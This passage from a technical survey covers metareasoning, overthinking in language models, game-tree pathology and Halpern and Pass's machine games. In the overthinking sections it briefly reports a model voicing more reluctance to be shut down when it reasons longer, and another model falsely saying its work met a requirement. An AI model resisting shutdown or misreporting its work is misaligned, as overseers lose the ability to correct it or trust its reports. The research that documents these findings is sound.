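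The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raised the model's probability of answering correctly, and γ sets the penalty per token. The researchers kept the chains that scored above average for their question, trained the model on them, and repeated the process. They compared the method with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on reasoning that led to right answers, regardless of length. The table gives averages over four sets of questions on science, common sense, mathematics and logic.

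| Model | Method | Accuracy (rescaled) | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Worked examples in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | VOC training | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worked examples in the prompt | 56.4% | 254 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | VOC training | 63.5% | 146 |

VOC training used 23% fewer tokens than STaR on the smaller model and 32% fewer on the larger, and both reductions exceed the margin of error. Accuracy was slightly higher on both models, but the gains are within the margin of error.

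A model could save tokens without metareasoning by reasoning less about every question. To check whether the savings were selective, De Sabbata and colleagues compared easy and hard questions, counting a question as easy if the original model could answer it without reasoning. After VOC training, the smaller model wrote half as many tokens on easy questions as on hard ones (72 against 145), compared with about a third fewer after STaR training. The larger model wrote 36% fewer tokens on easy questions with either method, so VOC training seems to have shortened its reasoning without making it more selective. On a set of questions unlike those in training, VOC-trained models used 28% to 36% fewer tokens than STaR-trained ones. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 27.0% to 29.5% and the larger model's fell from 40.2% to 36.4%, but both differences are within the margin of error.

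Researchers need the right answer to calculate the score, so they can calculate it only during training. On new questions, the model follows a learned habit of reasoning for longer on some kinds of question, without estimating the VOC. Choosing how long to reason therefore takes no extra computation, which makes the model closer to a bounded-optimal program than to an agent that calculates when to stop.

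Other researchers have since tried simpler penalties. Arora and Zanette (2025), cited by De Sabbata and colleagues, shortened models' mathematical reasoning by adding a length penalty to the usual reward for a right answer. This penalty does not take into account what the model could have answered immediately. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the weighing of benefit against cost to agents that operate software through its graphical interface, and extends it to using tools, gathering evidence and checking results. Some computations in that setting are also actions, since a single tool call may both return information and click a button. The researchers therefore count tool calls separately from interactions with the software.

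### An environment that doesn't care how long the agent thinks

Standard metareasoning assumes that computation doesn't directly affect the outside world. *Learning to select computations* states that computations "have no external effects". They change the agent's beliefs and use up its resources, but they affect the world only when the agent acts. The model can allow for a world that changes with time, as in the intensive care example, where the patient may get worse while the program calculates. But her decline doesn't depend on what the program is calculating, or on her knowing that it can calculate.

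Suppose that in the game of Chicken, A thinks B's program is equally likely to swerve or go straight, and can find out which for free. Without computing, A expects 2 from either move. After computing, A would go straight against a program that swerves, for a payoff of 4, and swerve against one that goes straight, for a payoff of 1. The average is 2.5, so the computation has a VOC of 0.5 and A should run it. But if B's programmer knows that A can do this, the computation lowers A's payoff by 1, as it did earlier. A better estimate of the VOC would not correct the error, because the standard calculation holds B's program fixed, when B's programmer might change it in response to A's ability to compute.

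## When more computation makes a lone agent's choice worse

Even when computation is free and no rival knows about it, it can lower an agent's payoff by replacing a good choice with a bad one. The best-studied example comes from programs that play board games. These programs have opponents, but the loss doesn't depend on the opponent knowing how far ahead the program looked. The same loss occurs in one-player puzzles.

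### Game-tree pathology

A chess program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it looks a fixed number of moves ahead. It uses an evaluation function, such as a count of the pieces, to estimate how good each resulting position is for the program. It then works backwards by the minimax rule, which gives each earlier position the value of the best next position if it is the program's turn and the worst if it is the opponent's.

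Game-playing programs usually play better when they search deeper. Around 1980 the computer scientists Dana Nau and Don Beal independently discovered games in which deeper search makes programs play worse, an effect known as game-tree pathology.

Looking one move further ahead can make an evaluation less accurate. Take a game with two moves in every position, where one side or the other can always force a win. The evaluation function labels each position "won" or "lost" for the player to move, and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Suppose the player to move is in a lost position, so both moves lose. Evaluating the position directly gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Evaluating the two positions that follow and taking the better one gives the wrong answer 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²), because an error in either label makes the original position look won.

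Looking ahead makes the program's labels for other positions more accurate. If both moves win, the program mislabels the position only when both moves' labels are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. If one move wins and the other loses, the error rate is 9%. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, point out that looking ahead increases the error only in lost positions, but that any game worth playing must contain some.

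The errors can accumulate over many levels. The table is for a game in which a player who can win always has one winning move and one losing move. The evaluation function is still wrong 10% of the time, and the program picks at random if both moves look equally good.

| Moves searched ahead | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 8 | 59% |
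| 10 | 53% |

Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that searching deeper makes a program's choice of move worse in an infinite class of games with a similar structure. For almost every evaluation function with independent errors, the program's chance of choosing correctly approaches that of a random choice as the search deepens, because the program becomes more likely to give every move the same value and have to guess. The result applies only if the search stops before the end of the game, since a complete search always finds a winning move if there is one.

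Nau noted that chess and checkers seemed not to have the problem. The usual explanation is that nearby positions in real games have similar values. A player who is a queen ahead will usually still be ahead a move later, so neighbouring positions have related true values and related evaluation errors. An error that affects all the available moves equally does not change which one looks best. In one chess endgame that Zuckerman and colleagues describe, deeper search made the evaluations less accurate but the choice of move more accurate.

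Real games can also end early, which gives the program some exact values. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson ran a program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made play worse when the function recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various levels.

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, tested which factors contribute most to lookahead pathology, in which searching further ahead leads to worse choices. They used artificial game trees, two chess endgames, the African game kalah (with modified rules) and the 8-puzzle, in which one player slides numbered tiles into order. As *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarises their findings, pathology was most pronounced when many moves were available in each position, neighbouring positions differed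 a lot in value, and the evaluation function had few distinct values.

The effect was more common in real games than researchers had thought. Zuckerman and colleagues found that between 5.5% and 9.2% of chess endgame positions and 19.7% of 8-puzzle positions were pathological. Deeper search still helped overall in the chess endgames, but kalah was pathological throughout when players had enough moves to choose from. The 8-puzzle has no opponent, so the effect can also occur when an agent acts alone. *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* (Bulitko et al., 2003) had already reported this, and *Thinking Too Much* describes it as a practical problem for route-finding programs.

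### Longer reasoning in language models

Some language models use beam search, which repeatedly extends the N partial answers with the highest scores. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, dropped sharply once N was greater than 2. As with minimax, the cause may be picking the highest of many unreliable scores.

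Most research on overthinking is about a single line of reasoning that gets longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tests nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba on tasks designed to make longer reasoning fail. In one task, the model must count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange alongside irrelevant mathematics or computer code, and the correct answer is always two.

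The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the "controlled" comparison, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the "natural" one, they collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length.

| Task | Results with longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% in both comparisons. R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but only in the natural comparison. |
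| Counting, with irrelevant code | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80% in the controlled comparison, while OpenAI's o3 improved. |
| Predicting students' grades from their habits | Errors grew for Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini in the controlled comparison, but shrank for Qwen3-32B. |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4, o3 and R1 all did worse in the natural comparison. Controlled results were mixed. |

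Claude models became distracted by irrelevant details. OpenAI's models resisted these better, but tended to apply elaborate solutions to trivial questions that resembled famous paradoxes. Adding distractions to those questions helped o3, apparently by making the paradox harder to recognise. In the grades task, Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. In the longest answers to the logic puzzles, the models often second-guessed correct deductions. Gema and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more reluctance to be shut down when it reasoned for longer, though this is a change in stated preferences and not a wrong answer.

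They found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so the results show that longer reasoning can do harm, not that it usually does.

Even when longer attempts are less accurate, the length may not cause the errors, because a model may write more when an attempt is already going badly. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, compared shorter and longer attempts by the same model at the same question. In one small model, longer attempts were less accurate overall, but the difference disappeared when they compared only attempts that followed the same plan. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) similarly found that the share of reasoning steps that failed predicted errors more consistently than length did.

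R1's fall from 70% to 30% is therefore weak evidence that the extra reasoning caused the errors. Opus 4's decline is stronger evidence because it also appeared when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves. Wang and Reid's method would not detect any harm from a model reasoning so long that it abandons a good plan.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the natural comparison and found that longer answers were less accurate on every test when the prompt contained distracting material. Without that material, the results were mixed. This supports the link with distraction, but the comparison has the same weakness as the earlier one.

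Another way to avoid the problem is to interrupt a single line of reasoning at several points and ask for an answer at each. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) did this with six models and compared their accuracy after full reasoning with their accuracy at the best stopping point. But the researchers chose the best point after seeing the results. The highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high, so some early stopping point would look better than the end even if further reasoning did no harm.

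### Results for newer models

More reasoning usually helps recent models, with exceptions. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested whether models could work out what ambiguous words such as "this" refer to. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at its highest reasoning setting, but Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each scored lower after one of the increases in reasoning.

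Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models at different reasoning-effort settings. On 89 tasks in a computer terminal, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 at "high" and 73 at "extra high", gaining five tasks and losing eight. All eight models failed some tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest. However, each model tried each task only once per setting, and in repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. The lost tasks are therefore not good evidence that more reasoning made the models less likely to solve them.

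Gemini 3.5 Flash declined more clearly in *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers. Its success rate fell by 10.5 percentage points from low to high effort, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose by 7. But agents had only 20 steps per task, and more deliberation led them to use more steps, so a model could run out and fail even if its reasoning was sound.

None of these four studies of newer models used Gema and colleagues' tasks, so they leave open whether newer models would still fail them.

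### Which premise of Good's theorem fails?

Good's theorem applies only to an agent that knows how reliable its information is and can ignore it.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question and then rechecks its answer. Rechecking corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. On a hard question, where the first answer has a 50% chance of being right, rechecking raises that chance to 57.5%. On an easy question, where the first answer is 95% likely to be right, rechecking lowers the chance to 91.25%, because there are few wrong answers to correct. This fits the declines on counting questions that models could answer almost perfectly without reasoning. Distractions would lower accuracy further by making a recheck more likely to spoil a right answer.

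An agent that knew these rates would lose nothing by rechecking. If the recheck gave a different answer to the easy question, the first answer would still have an 83% chance of being right, so the agent would keep it. On the hard question, the new answer would be right 80% of the time, so the agent would switch. The recheck would therefore raise the agent's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points on the hard question and leave it unchanged on the easy one. Rechecking does harm only if the agent misjudges how reliable the recheck is or has to accept its answer.

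Minimax treats its estimates as exact, so it has to use the result of the deeper search even where a direct evaluation would be more reliable. Zuckerman and colleagues developed a version that tracks the probability of error and falls back on the direct evaluation when that is safer. In one example, the chance of error is 10% for a direct evaluation, 17.3% for ordinary minimax and 9.1% for the new version. In a game where ordinary minimax plays worse as it searches deeper, the new version largely avoided the decline.

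Language models also seem to misjudge their reasoning. In the paradox questions, they treated trivial problems as hard ones. Sun and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.6-sol reported that its work met a numerical requirement, but the work failed the official check. An agent that makes such mistakes can expect a positive VOC from a computation that will lower its payoff. In the grades task, giving models examples of other students with their real grades largely corrected the drift towards the wrong predictors.

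### Is this just bad metareasoning?

A defender of Good's theorem could reply that none of these computations really has negative value. On this view, the agent's metareasoning is at fault, because the agent should have stopped sooner or ignored the result.

The success of some simple remedies supports this. Sun and colleagues ran each model at its lowest setting and moved to the highest only if an outside check rejected the first answer. For every model and test, this did at least as well as always using the highest setting. On the terminal tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6%, and the cost fell by 17.4%. The method keeps the first answer available, as Good's proof requires. But the outside check is an observation, which gives the agent information it could not have got by thinking.

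Without such a check, an agent has to know when to trust its own reasoning. In the recheck example, it should accept a changed answer only if its first answer was less than 80% likely to be right. That probability is difficult to estimate for an agent that misjudges its reasoning. When Sun and colleagues let models choose their own effort settings from the task description, the models did no better overall than with random settings.

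Bad metareasoning is also only part of the reason that deeper minimax search can lead to worse choices. A better rule for when to stop searching would reduce the harm, but Zuckerman and colleagues improved the program by changing how it combines its estimates, which let it keep searching deeply where that helped.

The reply is right that a better agent could use the same computation without loss, but the gross value of deliberation depends on the agent that does it. If that agent can't tell that a result is misleading and will follow it, the value is negative, and the agent would do better to think less about such questions.

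## Machine games: players who choose programs and pay for running them

A lone agent can choose a program while treating the rest of the world as fixed. When several agents choose programs, the best choice for each may depend on what the others choose, so we look for an equilibrium among programs. Game theorists began doing this in the 1980s for games that the same players play many times.

Repeated games have far more strategies than anyone could consider. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, the game theorist Abraham Neyman writes that if two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, a game with two moves, 100 times, the number of pure strategies has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. His earlier paper *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) had therefore limited each player to strategies that a finite automaton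 of a certain size can carry out. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and a table gives the next state for every move the other player might make. In a game with two moves, a machine that copies the opponent's last move needs only two states.

Players lose no payoff for computation within the limit, but a player with a higher limit can have an advantage. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Neyman shows that if they play for a very long time and one player has an automaton with n states, an opponent with somewhat more than 2ⁿ states can win almost every round. If the opponent's size grows more slowly than exponentially with n, the advantage disappears as n increases.

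In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1986) charged players a tiny fee for each state in their automaton, used or not, instead of limiting the number of states. The fee only breaks ties, because players care first about their average payoff and then about the number of states. It still affects which threats they can make, because a player saves the fee by removing a state whose only purpose is to punish an opponent who never misbehaves. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, called this kind of contest a "machine game".

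### The definition

Halpern and Pass generalised Rubinstein's approach. Their players choose Turing machines instead of finite automata. The penalty for computing depends on the input as well as the program, since the same program may finish quickly on one input and run for years on another. A player's payoff can also depend on how much the other players compute, which earlier models did not allow. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) gives the example of a player who needs to solve a problem before a rival does.

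A complexity function assigns a number to each run of a program. The number could measure running time, memory, program length or, as in Rubinstein's model, the number of states. It could also include the effort of finding a strategy to replace the one the player already has.

The full model is a Bayesian machine game. "Bayesian" means that players may have private information, called their types. The table lists the model's components, with the number game from the first section as an example.

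| Component | Meaning | In the number game |
|---|---|---|
| [m] | The players, numbered 1 to m | One player |
| 𝓜 | The programs they can choose from | Turing machines |
| T | The possible combinations of types, with one type for each player and one for "nature" | The odd numbers with n binary digits |
| Pr | A probability distribution over T | Every number is equally likely |
| C₁, …, Cₘ | A complexity function for each player | Running time |
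| u₁, …, uₘ | A payoff function for each player, which depends on all the types, actions and complexities | $2, $1 or −$1,000, minus the price of the running time |

Nature's type covers facts that no player sees but that affect the payoffs. Each player's program receives that player's type, tᵢ, and a string of random bits, rᵢ, which work like coin tosses. The program's output is the player's action, and a program that never halts counts as taking a special action of its own. Player i's expected utility is then:

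Uᵢ(M₁, …, Mₘ) = E[uᵢ(t, a, c)]

where aⱼ = Mⱼ(tⱼ; rⱼ) and cⱼ = Cⱼ(Mⱼ, tⱼ; rⱼ) for each player j

Here a is the list of all players' actions and c is the list of their complexities. The average is over both the types and the random bits. The programs form a Nash equilibrium if no player would do better with a different one:

Uᵢ(Mᵢ, M₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(Mᵢ′, M₋ᵢ) for every player i and every program Mᵢ′ in 𝓜

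M₋ᵢ stands for the other players' programs. The programs form an ε-equilibrium if no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching programs.

### The best program can be wrong for every input

In one version of the number game, Halpern and Pass draw a random odd number between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹ and keep the same stakes as before. Printing a fixed answer takes one unit of time. Running a program for two units or more lowers the payoff by 2, and testing any of these numbers for primality takes more than two units. About 3% of the numbers are prime, which gives the averages in the last column.

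| Program | Payoff if prime | Payoff if composite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tests the number and answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always prints "composite" | −1,000 | 2 | about −27 |
| Always prints "prime" | 2 | −1,000 | about −971 |

Overall, the best program always declines, but for any particular number, a program that computes nothing would do better. Always printing "prime" would earn 2 if the number is prime, and always printing "composite" would earn 2 if it is composite.

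This can't happen in an ordinary Bayesian game. If a strategy did badly for one type, the player could change the action for that type alone and have a better strategy overall. In the number game, making an exception for one number takes computation. Suppose a program prints "prime" when it receives one particular prime and declines otherwise. It has to read the number to recognise it, which takes more than two units of time, so its payoff for that prime is 0, less than the 1 it would have earned by declining.

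A player can pick out the program that prints the right answer only if they already know whether the number is prime. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their example assumes this knowledge. For a player who doesn't have it, they suggest adding one state in which the number is prime and one in which it is composite, much like the "impossible" worlds described earlier. With the payoffs in the table, a player who gave the number a 3% chance of being prime would decline even after seeing the number.

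When the player chooses the program also matters. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, Halpern and Pass define separate kinds of equilibrium for players who commit to a strategy before the game and players who can reconsider during it. Their 2011 summary of the framework had defined a strategy differently, letting players pick a different program for each type. If players pay only for running time, this definition makes the number game trivial. A strategy could assign a program that prints "prime" to every prime and one that prints "composite" to every other number, and earn 2 every time. All the difficult work would go into choosing the program, which is free. The later definition prevents this by requiring one program to handle every number.

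### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

John Nash proved that every ordinary finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies, but a machine game may have none. In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 if they tie. The ordinary game's only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Halpern and Pass assign a complexity of 1 to a program that always plays the same move and 2 to a program that randomises, then subtract the complexity from the player's payoff.

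This game has no equilibrium. If A's program randomises, its expected result is a weighted average of the results that rock, paper and scissors would each get against B's program, so at least one fixed move does just as well. That move also has a lower complexity, so A would gain at least 1 by switching to it. So A cannot be randomising in equilibrium, and by the same argument neither can B. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them is not winning, and that player could win by switching to the move that beats the other's.

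The argument holds whenever the three fixed moves have the same computation cost and randomising has a higher one, whatever the difference. Randomising protects a player from an opponent who would exploit a predictable move. If the opponent is also randomising, the player doesn't need that protection and does better with a fixed move. But the opponent can then exploit that move.

Making some computation free doesn't restore the equilibrium. Suppose the first 10,000 steps are free and any further steps cost something. Some fixed move is always a best reply, and playing it is free, so in equilibrium neither program would ever go past 10,000 steps. Since all the computing would then be free, the programs would have to form an equilibrium of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, in which each move has a probability of exactly 1/3. A program that tosses a fair coin at most 10,000 times can't produce this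 probability. It would have to play rock on exactly a third of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ equally likely sequences of tosses, and that number is not divisible by 3.

A program that tosses a fair coin can come extremely close to playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. It tosses the coin twice and plays rock after two heads, paper after heads then tails, and scissors after tails then heads. After two tails it tries again, but if it gets 10,000 tails in a row, it gives up and plays rock. An opponent who knows this can always play paper, which gains an average of only 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ per game.

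Halpern and Pass think that assuming randomising lowers a player's payoff might help explain how people play. People find it hard to behave randomly. Rock-paper-scissors has strategy books and a world championship, and its best players can't be randomising uniformly, since nobody can expect to beat an opponent that way.

Randomising can raise a player's payoff, even after any deduction for using randomness. Some randomised programs can test whether a number is prime much faster than programs that use no randomness, with a small chance of error. If the deduction for computing rises sharply after some amount of time, a randomised test may finish before that point when no reliable test without randomness does, which would make it strictly better than every program that doesn't randomise. In an ordinary game, a mixed strategy can never be strictly better than all of the pure strategies it mixes.

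### When an equilibrium exists

Halpern and Pass prove two existence theorems. The first covers games in which computation is free. Such a game has a Nash equilibrium if it is computable, has a finite number of types, and limits the length of programs' outputs. A game is computable if a Turing machine can calculate its probabilities and payoffs to any desired accuracy.

Nash's theorem does not directly guarantee an equilibrium in a machine game, even when there are finitely many types and actions and computation does not affect payoffs. Such a game has the same payoffs as an ordinary finite game, which must have an equilibrium, but the players are Turing machines and may not be able to play it. Some games have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, and an equilibrium could also involve probabilities that no machine can calculate.

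The proof first shows that at least one equilibrium has computable probabilities. The conditions for an equilibrium form a finite list of polynomial inequalities in the players' probabilities. By Nash's theorem, these inequalities have a solution in the real numbers. The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem implies that if such inequalities have computable coefficients and a real solution, they also have a solution in the computable numbers.

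The players' machines must then choose actions with these probabilities. Each machine divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per action, with lengths equal to the probabilities. It generates a random binary fraction one digit at a time and stops once the digits determine which segment the fraction falls in. For rock-paper-scissors, the segments meet at 1/3 and 2/3. If the first two digits are 00, the fraction is at most 1/4 and the machine plays rock. If they are 01, the fraction could be on either side of 1/3, so the machine needs another digit. Overall, the machine needs three digits on average and stops with probability 1, but no fixed number of digits is always enough. The method therefore works when all computation is free but fails when only the first 10,000 steps are free.

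The second theorem allows computation to lower a player's payoff, as long as randomising doesn't. Each player has a finite set of programs that use no randomness, and can choose among them at random. The complexity of a run is that of the program chosen, with nothing added for the random choice. A computable game with finitely many types then has a Nash equilibrium, because choosing a program is like choosing a move in an ordinary finite game. The rest of the proof is as before. In rock-paper-scissors, a randomising program would have a complexity of 1, like a fixed move, and the usual equilibrium would return.

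*An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, by Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, also studies games in which each strategy has an added cost, and its model treats randomising as free. Halpern and Pass suggest a reason to accept this assumption, based on the economist Robert Aumann's interpretation of mixed strategies, in which the probabilities describe what the other players believe about someone who is actually using a fixed program. Randomising adds no cost under this interpretation because no player actually randomises. This interpretation fits a player facing a stranger from a varied population better than one facing the same opponent repeatedly.

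Free randomness does not guarantee an equilibrium if players have infinitely many programs to choose from. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2015) describes a contest to solve as many puzzles as possible from a set of increasing difficulty. The puzzles use one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Players can use any program whose running time is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem (such as its square or cube), and running time within this limit does not reduce their payoff. For any such program, another runs longer and solves more puzzles. If suitable one-way functions exist, the game has no equilibrium, not even an approximate one when ε is small. The researchers compare the contest to Bitcoin, whose miners compete to solve cryptographic puzzles with ever more powerful computers.

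### Free foresight, arbitrary prices and missing advice

In machine games, players pay to run a program but not to work out which program to run. They also know in advance how long each program will take and what it will achieve. Rubinstein similarly, and openly, left out the cost of computing the best rules of behaviour. Choosing a program raises the regress problem of metareasoning in a harder form, because the best program now depends on the programs that other players choose.

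Halpern and Pass reply that the model suits players with enough experience to know how the programs behave. The model can also allow for uncertainty about running times by letting complexity depend on the state of nature. But the players would still need probabilities for statements such as "this program will halt within 10,000 steps", and working those out also takes computation. Programs could calculate the probabilities and payoffs themselves, though the extra computation would lower the player's payoff. It would then be unclear what makes a decision optimal for a player who doesn't yet have any probabilities.

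They suggest that each player start with a few programs it understands, one of which is to think. Thinking might produce more programs or better estimates of how the existing ones perform, and the player could stop when it believed it had enough good options. This is close to the metalevel decision problems that Hay and colleagues defined for a single agent. Without this change, a machine game models extensively tested software better than it models a person facing an unfamiliar opponent.

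Another objection is that the model can be made to fit any behavior, because for any ordinary game and any strategies that a Turing machine can carry out, some complexity function makes those strategies an equilibrium. In Chicken, suppose that any program that might swerve has a complexity of 2. If the other driver swerves, swerving is now worth 1 and going straight is worth 4. If the other driver goes straight, swerving is worth −1 and going straight is worth 0. Both drivers therefore go straight whatever they expect the other to do, so this choice of complexity function makes a crash the equilibrium outcome.

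Halpern and Pass respond that people do stick with strategies they know to be imperfect, because changing takes effort. That is a good reason to include such costs in a model, but it doesn't establish how large they should be, so an explanation that relies on them needs independent evidence of their size. They propose using behavioural experiments to measure the cost of computation in different games, which would supply some of that evidence.

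The opposite objection is that the theory offers no guidance on how to play games that have no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass answer that an ε-equilibrium always exists for some ε, that it can still be a useful guide, and that it becomes an exact equilibrium if switching programs costs slightly more than ε. This reply works well for rock-paper-scissors with 10,000 free steps, where ε can be almost zero. It is much weaker for the version in which randomising has a complexity of 2. Any player who randomises there could gain at least 1 by switching to a fixed move, and if neither randomises, someone could gain at least 1 by changing moves. The smallest possible ε is therefore 1, which is the difference between winning and tying. Adding a switching cost also relies on the freedom to choose costs that the previous objection was about.

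### Discounting payoffs by computing time

A narrower model leaves less room to choose prices. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, shrink a player's payoff by a constant factor for every step of computation:

payoff after t steps = (1 − δ)ᵗ × payoff in the original game

The discount rate δ can differ between players. If two players' payoffs both halve every second, but one has a computer that performs a million operations a second and the other a trillion, their discount rates per operation are roughly one in a million and one in a trillion. A modeller could measure these rates from the players' hardware and patience instead of choosing them to fit their behaviour.

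Fortnow and Santhanam call a pair of programs a uniform equilibrium if, in the limit as computers get faster and the discount rates approach zero, neither player can gain by switching to any other fixed program. Such an equilibrium exists whenever payoffs are non-negative, bounded and computable, even if players have infinitely many actions. Every Nash equilibrium of an ordinary finite game also has a corresponding uniform equilibrium, since a few steps of randomising hardly reduce payoffs when discount rates are near zero.

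Their main example is a game in which Alice sends Bob a whole number and Bob tries to find its prime factors. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. If computing were free, Bob would always win. With discounting, Bob wins in every uniform equilibrium if factoring is easy for typical numbers. If factoring is hard, there is a uniform equilibrium in which Alice sends a long random number and Bob gives up immediately. Bob's discount rate is lower than Alice's, but only by a fixed power, so factoring a number that Alice can write down without losing much of her payoff would still use up nearly all of Bob's.

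There is also an equilibrium in which Bob wins even though factoring is hard. Bob's program factors whatever it receives, however long that takes, and Alice sends the number 2. Alice gains nothing by sending a longer number, because Bob would still factor it, at great loss to himself. Fortnow and Santhanam argue that Alice, who moves first, can choose the equilibrium in which she wins. Their argument requires that Bob can abandon the slow program when a long number arrives.

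The model has a loophole similar to the one in the number game. If Bob can choose a new program each time the discount rates fall, he could use one that contains a table of every number Alice might send, along with its factors. Looking up the answer is fast, so Bob wins however hard factoring is. The table would have to grow exponentially as the discount rates fell, but discounting lowers payoffs only for time spent, not for program size. Fortnow and Santhanam suggest limiting program size as well. The more general model handles this more easily because its complexity function can include program size from the start.

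Discounting also reduces each player's payoff based only on its own computing time. Fortnow and Santhanam defend this for games in which players move independently, since a player who finishes early can do something else with the time. Because the discount ignores other players' computing time, the model can't directly represent a player who cares only about being faster than a rival, though a machine game can.

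Rivals who compete by computing can lose their whole payoff, as the Largest Integer game shows. Each player names a whole number, and the larger number wins 100. If the numbers are equal, each player gets 50. The ordinary game has no equilibrium, because a player can always name a larger number. When payoffs are discounted for computing time, with no fixed relation between the two discount rates, the game has a uniform equilibrium, but both players spend so long writing down enormous numbers that their payoffs fall to zero. Each would have received almost 50 if both had written "1" and stopped. If one player has a much faster computer, the game also has equilibria in which that player wins by naming a number so long that the other's payoff would fall to zero in the time needed to beat it.

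## How a price on thinking changes which outcomes are stable

In the Largest Integer game, both players compute so much that they lose everything they could have won. But a cost on computing can help players by removing an option that each would use against the other. If that cost then falls, both can end up worse off, even if neither ever incurs it.

### Cooperation that depends on losing count

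Halpern and Pass show this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. So both players defect and get −3 each, although they would get 3 each by cooperating. Repeating the game for a fixed number of rounds doesn't change this if reasoning is free. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. By this argument, called backward induction, both players defect in every round of any equilibrium.

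Now suppose the players choose programs, and a player's payoff falls by a fixed amount if their program uses memory. Tit for tat is a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It needs no memory, because each player sees the other's last move before choosing. The game has N > 2 rounds, and payoffs in round m are multiplied by dᵐ, with d between 0.5 and 1, so later rounds count for less.

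If both players use tit for tat, they always cooperate. A player who defected only in the last round would get 5 instead of 3 in that round, and the other player could not respond. After discounting, the gain is worth 2dᴺ. But the player's program would have to count the rounds, which takes memory. If the charge for that memory is at least 2dᴺ, the player is no better off defecting.

Defecting earlier doesn't help, even if memory is free. A player who first defects in round k gains 2dᵏ, but tit for tat defects in the next round, where the player then gets at best −3 instead of 3. That loss is at least 6dᵏ⁺¹, which exceeds the gain whenever d is above 1/3.

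A program without memory could still defect at random and hope to hit the last round. But it is at least as likely to defect for the first time before the last round as in it. Even if the two were equally likely, and the early defection came as late as possible, the combined gain would be:

2dᴺ − (6dᴺ − 2dᴺ⁻¹) = dᴺ⁻¹(2 − 4d)

This is negative when d is above 0.5. So a player can beat tit for tat only by counting the rounds, and a charge of 2dᴺ is enough to deter counting.

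With d = 0.9 and 20 rounds, the charge for memory needs to be only about 0.24, which is what a player gains by counting rounds against tit for tat. Each player's total is then about 23.7, and neither incurs the charge, because tit for tat doesn't use memory. If memory carried no charge, both would defect throughout and get about −23.7, which is 47.4 less than under cooperation. The required charge falls as the game gets longer, from 1.18 for 5 rounds to 0.01 for 50.

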